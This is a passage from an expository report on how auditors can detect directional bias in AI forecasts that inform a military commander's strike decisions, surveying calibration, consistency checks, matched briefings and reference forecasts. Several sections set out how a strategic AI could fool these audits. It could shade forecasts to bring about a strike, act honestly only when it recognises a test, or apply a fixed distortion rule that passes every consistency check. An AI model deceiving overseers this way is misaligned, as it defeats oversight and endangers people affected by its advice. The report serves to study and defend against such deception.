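Decision calibration also gives the commander a reason to trust forecasts that are not calibrated at every value. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a cautious decision-maker who prepares for the worst case that a calibration guarantee allows. They prove that if the forecasts are decision-calibrated, the best policy is still to take them at face value. This result is most useful for forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as which of ten moves an enemy will make. Kiyani and colleagues note that the data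 needed to fully calibrate such a forecaster without harming its accuracy grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

The guarantee covers only the decisions the auditor tested. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* suggests that a forecaster advertise the set of loss functions it has prepared for, so that users can check whether theirs is included. A commander whose threshold moves from 12% to 20% in a crisis would need to check again.

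This test also lacks the outcomes that would be most useful to it, because once the commander has struck first, no one can find out whether the forecast attack would have happened. Foster and Hart (2021) suggest choosing at random when a forecast is close to the threshold, because the two actions then have nearly the same expected loss and the user learns what each one leads to. That is reasonable for an extra patrol or a higher state of alert, where a wrong choice does little damage, but few commanders would accept it for a first strike.

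Decision calibration does not prevent merging. The AI that always says 20% is decision-calibrated, because the commander always strikes and attacks come in 20% of weeks. Tang and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond this example. Their method lets a forecaster restricted to decision-calibrated predictions influence a single user as effectively as one that knows all the underlying probabilities and commits to a rule in advance.

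To find merging, the auditor has to define some groups by facts known before each forecast, not only by the forecast or the action. Enemy troop movements, the season or the source of the intelligence could each separate dangerous weeks from quiet ones. The auditor should also name the high-stakes subjects in advance, such as first strikes and civilian casualties, and test each separately, so that a long record on supply convoys can't dilute a bias in forecasts on those subjects. Each of these tests will still have few outcomes.

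*Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster who knows the list of tests can pass them all, even if the list is infinite. But to pass, the forecaster has to make its average forecast match the frequency of events in every group on the list, so in the long run it can't keep a directional bias in any of them. It can still give the same forecast to events with different risks within a group, and it can exaggerate risks in groups that aren't on the list.

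## Signs of bias that need no outcomes

An auditor can question an AI hundreds of times in a day, long before any outcome is known. Checking the answers for contradictions can reveal an average gap of three points with 100 pairs of questions or fewer, and comparing them with a second forecaster's answers can reveal a gap of that size with about 70 questions. Neither method shows which of two conflicting numbers is right. Checking for contradictions will also miss an AI that exaggerates the danger in the same way in every answer.

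### Asking for both chances

The simplest check is to ask for the probability that something will happen and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it won't. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call these questions inverted pairs and use them in OptimismBench, their test of 16 models. They score each pair, in percentage points, as

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

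In one of Cho and Koshiyama's 60 scenarios, a student has attended most classes but is less sure of some topics. One question asks for the chance that the student passes the exam, and the other asks for the chance that the student does not. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Each model answered every question five to ten times. Fourteen models had positive average scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had pessimistic scores of −5.1 and −7.7.

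The standard deviation of the scores across scenarios was 6 to 12 points, depending on the model. At the usual false-alarm rate and power, an auditor would therefore need about 30 to 100 scenarios to detect an average gap of three points. Even asking each question ten times would take at most 2,000 short queries.

Cho and Koshiyama also asked 15 control questions that stated the answer, for example that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average gap was zero. The models can therefore report complementary probabilities correctly, and the gap appears only when they have to form a judgement, as they usually must for questions about an enemy's intentions.

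The gap can also change when a developer retrains a model. Post-training shifted it in opposite directions for the Qwen and Llama models, and from −17.5 to +36.0 for Google's small Gemma-2-2b. An auditor can repeat the test the day a new version arrives, but has to build a new record of outcomes from scratch.

### What the gap measures

If two complementary answers add up to 110%, their errors must total at least ten points, whatever the true chance is. At least one answer is therefore wrong, but the sum doesn't show which. It also doesn't measure δ, as the table shows for an attack with a true chance of 10%.

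| Forecaster | Stated chance of attack | Stated chance of no attack | Skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Overstates whatever it is asked about | 13% | 93% | +6 |
| Overstates only the chance of attack | 13% | 90% | +3 |
| Overstates the danger consistently | 13% | 87% | 0 |
| Overstates the danger more when asked about peace | 13% | 84% | −3 |

The last four forecasters all give the attack a 13% chance, yet some of their scores are positive and others negative. The formula treats the two answers alike, so a positive score shows only that their total is too high, not that the model favours the good outcome. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose answers averaged about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones. In another of their examples, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The resulting score of −8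 counts as pessimistic, but a model that understated the risk of failure could give the same answers.

A general tendency to overstate the probability of whatever the question mentions could explain many of the positive scores. The NATO officials in Friedman's survey had this tendency, and the three models that Spiro tested leaned towards "yes". Complementary numbers can also fail to add up when nothing is being forecast. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the numbers people attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", do not sum to the full scale, and that language models' numbers come closer to it.

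This habit still matters in a headquarters, where staff are more likely to ask about attacks than about quiet weeks. It is easy to correct. If the AI states 13% for an attack and 93% for no attack, the second answer implies a 7% chance of attack, and the average of 13% and 7% is the true 10%. Averaging does not help the consistent forecaster, whose two answers both imply a 13% chance of attack.

A model's advice can also differ from what its probabilities suggest. In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they recommended an action and, separately, its alternative. GPT-5.4 scored −37.4 on these ratings, compared with +10.0 on probabilities. Unlike two complementary probabilities, the two ratings don't have to add up to 100, so the negative score may only mean that GPT-5.4 recommended neither option strongly. An auditor should still test recommendations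 separately if the commander receives them.

### Wider consistency checks

Probabilities have to obey other rules too. A missile strike followed by an invasion can't be more likely than a missile strike, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten such rules into automatic tests.

One measure of inconsistency between forecasts is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose an AI gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins. A trader who sells it a ticket on each candidate collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use a version of this measure based on the log score, and count a pair of answers as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least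 0.01. Answers of 50% and 60% to opposite questions just exceed this threshold, but answers of 13% for an attack and 90% for no attack would score only 0.002 and pass. The measure also doesn't show the direction of an error, so an auditor looking for a small directional bias should instead average the signed gaps between the AI's answers and what consistency requires.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the test on opposite questions more than half the time. Forecasters in the study with fewer violations overall tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85. The test on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of up to 0.92. The test on opposite questions, which OptimismBench uses, had a negative correlation on questions drawn from news articles, so its result is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts.

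More consistent models may be more accurate only because stronger models tend to be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts violated that rule less often but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. They also note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the tests, and warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass without forecasting any better.

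Newer models pass the simplest tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two of them, one of which checks that they never give Bitcoin a higher chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000. A harder test breaks a forecast into parts. Suppose an AI puts the chance of an attack at 13%. In separate conversations, it gives a 20% chance that enemy units will leave their barracks, a 30% chance of attack if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. These answers imply a chance of attack of

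0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%

so the figure the commander sees is three points higher than the AI's other answers support. One such gap could be noise, but the same gap over many forecasts would be a reason to investigate.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models this way. Each question came with records from which the models had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their parts by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 points. Other models had larger gaps, and some models' gaps persisted when Potash reworded the questions. But the gaps mostly varied from question to question, and the small average leans differed in direction between models, so they are not evidence of a shared directional bias.

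The gaps are more useful for choosing which forecasts to examine. Within each model, errors were two to five times as large for answers with large gaps as for answers with small ones, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Replacing the direct answer with the one implied by the parts isn't a reliable correction, because the implied answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

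Potash's questions contained much more evidence than the short scenarios in OptimismBench, so the newest models might still contradict themselves on vaguer questions.

### Changing only the names or the stakes

An auditor can also look for a preference by changing one detail that should not affect the answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two unnamed countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs. In one account, one country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace and is shot down. They put each country in both roles and asked, in separate questions, which had acted more justifiably and which less. If a preference for one country is real, the two questions should get opposite answers. Only 31 accounts met this standard reliably enough for the main analysis.

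Post-training shifted preferences towards the side of the model's maker in six of the seven small models tested. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from nearly neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six out of seven is weak evidence of a general pattern, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, but Qwen's shift is far too large to be chance.

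Country names can affect which position a model prefers, even when it has read both sides' positions. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini preferred the American position over the Chinese one in 81% of cases, but in only 26% after the researchers swapped the country names.

Both studies measure which side a model favors, not how it forecasts. Swapping names in a forecasting question is harder to interpret, because real countries have different histories, so an honest forecaster should give them different chances of attacking. The auditor could avoid this problem by using invented countries, but an AI might have no bias about those.

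A better test for a strategic forecaster is to vary how the commander will use the forecast. Two briefings could be identical except for the commander's rule. In one, the commander will strike if the forecast chance of an attack is above 12%. In the other, the commander will strike only if it is below 12%, because the plan depends on surprising an unprepared enemy. In both cases the AI is forecasting the chance of an attack if the commander waits, so its answer should be the same. An AI with an innocent bias would give the same figure both times, such as 13%. An AI that shades its forecasts to bring about a strike would raise the figure in the first case and lower it in the second.

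If the answers to matched briefings typically differ by five points for unrelated reasons, fewer than 20 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of three points. This test can distinguish an innocent bias from a strategic one, which outcomes alone cannot. But it works only if the AI believes both briefings, because an AI that recognises the test can give the same honest answer to both.

### Measuring the effect of slanted text

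An AI with no preference can still pick up a bias from what it reads. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) measured this with 111 prediction markets about Ukraine, 65 of them about whether one side would capture a particular place by a given date. They first gave three models only an overview of each market and its recent prices. They then added English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments, and compared the two sets of forecasts.

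On the territorial questions, the models' forecasts of the price a week later were too favourable to Russian capture by an average of 2.0 points without the extra material and 3.4 points with it. This increase ranged from a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the average error only slightly, to 3.2 points.

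The 1.4-point increase is nearly half the bias in the running example. An auditor could measure it without any outcomes by comparing the same model's answers to the same questions. But a shift is not necessarily an error, since news should change a forecast. To show that this one was an error, Khandoga and colleagues compared the forecasts with later market prices, which overstated the chance of Russian capture by 3.5 points.

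They also found that when the English material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64 to 72% of the time, and compared this with the 50% expected from coin tosses. That comparison is too harsh because only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", so most prices eventually had to fall, and even random pushes upwards would usually have been wrong. The evidence that the text changed the models' forecasts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate.

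### Comparison with a reference forecast

A more direct check is to have another forecaster, such as a panel of analysts, answer the same questions and to average the signed differences. Suppose two honest forecasters typically differ by 10 points on a single question, in either direction. The number of questions needed to detect an average gap of three points is then

n = 2.487² × 10² / 3² ≈ 70

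compared with about 720 outcomes for the calibration test. The saving comes from replacing the outcome, which is always 0 or 100%, with a number much closer to the AI's forecast. In the running example, luck makes a single outcome miss the true chance by 30 points on average, in the sense of a standard deviation, which is three times as much as the two forecasters differ.

Questions about the same crisis still carry less information than independent ones. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3 between the differences, the auditor would need about 260 questions instead of 70.

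The larger difficulty is interpreting the gap. If the AI states 13% and the panel 10%, the AI may be exaggerating, or it may have read a report that the panel didn't see. The auditor can give both the same information, but the AI may still use it better. The comparison measures only the difference between the two forecasters' biases:

average gap = AI's bias − reference's bias

Suppose that before comparing the two forecasters, the auditor thinks each is equally likely to be biased in either direction, with a standard deviation of three points. If the AI's forecasts are then three points higher than the other forecaster's, the best estimate of the AI's own bias is 1.5 points, and there is a 24% chance that the AI does not overstate the danger. With more questions, the auditor could measure the gap more precisely but still could not tell how much of it comes from each forecaster.

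References can easily have biases of this size. The US intelligence agencies' prediction market overstated the chance of events by about 17 points in one sample, and the Ukraine markets overstated it by 3.5 points. A reference is therefore much more useful if it has a track record on similar questions, although building that record requires outcomes.

### References that share the bias

Another AI is the easiest reference to get, but it may make the same mistakes as the one being tested. Spiro examined 568 Metaculus questions and concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behave like "a single oracle with noise". Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

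The correlation alone doesn't prove this. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When an unlikely event happens, every honest forecaster has a large error in the same direction. For example, if two unbiased forecasters make independent errors around a true chance of 10% and typically differ from each other by 10 points, the correlation between their errors measured this way is about 0.95.

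The average errors are clearer evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overstated the chance of a "yes". They also show that using one model as a reference for another can be misleading. GPT-4o's bias was larger than Claude's, so an auditor who checked Claude against GPT-4o would find Claude 4.7 points lower and might wrongly conclude that it understated the chances.

The auditor should choose references that are likely to make different mistakes, such as human analysts, a statistical model of past conflicts and an AI from a developer in another country. If all of them give lower probabilities than the audited AI, a bias shared by the references is a less likely explanation for the gap, though still possible if they all rely on the same reports.

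### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

A scoring rule can also use reference forecasts in place of outcomes. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) developed such rules in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* to grade forecasts immediately. Their example is a forecast of a military coup in Yemen, which would otherwise go ungraded until the question resolved. A common choice of reference forecast, or proxy, is the average forecast of a crowd (Himmelstein, 2021).

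In the version based on the Brier score, the forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between its forecast q and the proxy r. If the proxy's errors average zero, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + variance of r

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster still does best by stating the true chance p. The proxy can be inaccurate on individual questions as long as it is right on average. Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

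If the proxy typically misses the true chance by 10 points, an auditor needs about 275 questions to show that the running example's biased AI scores worse than a truthful forecaster. The same comparison takes about 2,500 outcomes with ordinary Brier scores. But averaging the signed differences from the proxy takes only about 70 questions, so scores are again an inefficient way to find a directional bias. They are more useful for ranking forecasters or rewarding them quickly.

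If the proxy is biased, the AI gets its best expected score by sharing the bias, for example by overstating the danger by three points when the crowd does. An AI that knows the crowd's forecast can also get a perfect score by copying it.

Peer prediction avoids comparing a forecast with a single reference value. In the method of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model scores well if its answer helps another model, called the expert, predict other participants' answers. The paper presents the method as resistant to deception, even by models stronger than their evaluators.

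An informative answer can still be biased. If the AI always adds three percentage points and the expert has learned this, a forecast of 13% is as useful as an honest 10%. Grading by usefulness is better suited to detecting an AI that withholds information. For example, the AI might give the same forecast for quiet and dangerous weeks, which a calibration test cannot detect. Grading by usefulness can detect this only if the other participants know something about the difference between those weeks.

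### A bias without contradictions

A strategic forecaster can pass every consistency check by making all its answers fit the same false picture. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why with a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Under this theorem, bettors can't guarantee a profit against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Once an AI has passed a complete set of these checks, no further test of the same answers can show it to be inconsistent, even if the distribution that fits them doesn't match the world.

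The AI can do this with a simple rule. It starts from its honest beliefs, makes every scenario in which the enemy attacks about a third more likely relative to the rest, and works out all its answers from the result. In the earlier example, its honest answers would be a 20% chance that units leave their barracks, a 30% chance of attack if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. The rule turns these into 21%, 37% and 7%, which combine to a 13% chance of attack. The AI would put the chance of no attack at 87%, so checking an inverted pair wouldn't reveal the bias either. Because the rule is fixed, the AI doesn't have to remember what it said in other conversations.

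The false picture also slightly biases forecasts of events that resolve sooner. The AI's probability that units will leave their barracks is about 1.3 percentage points too high. An auditor would need about 5,700 outcomes to detect that error, compared with 720 for the error in its attack forecasts.

Consistency checks therefore find careless bias much more readily than careful bias. They are good at catching an AI that responds to the wording of a question or exaggerates only the headline figure. A reference forecast can still expose an AI that exaggerates consistently, because its 13% remains three points above an accurate panel's 10%. But if the AI knows which questions the panel will answer, it can be honest on those and exaggerate the rest. The auditor should choose the panel's questions at random after the AI has answered, and include the secret questions on which the commander would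 otherwise have no second opinion.
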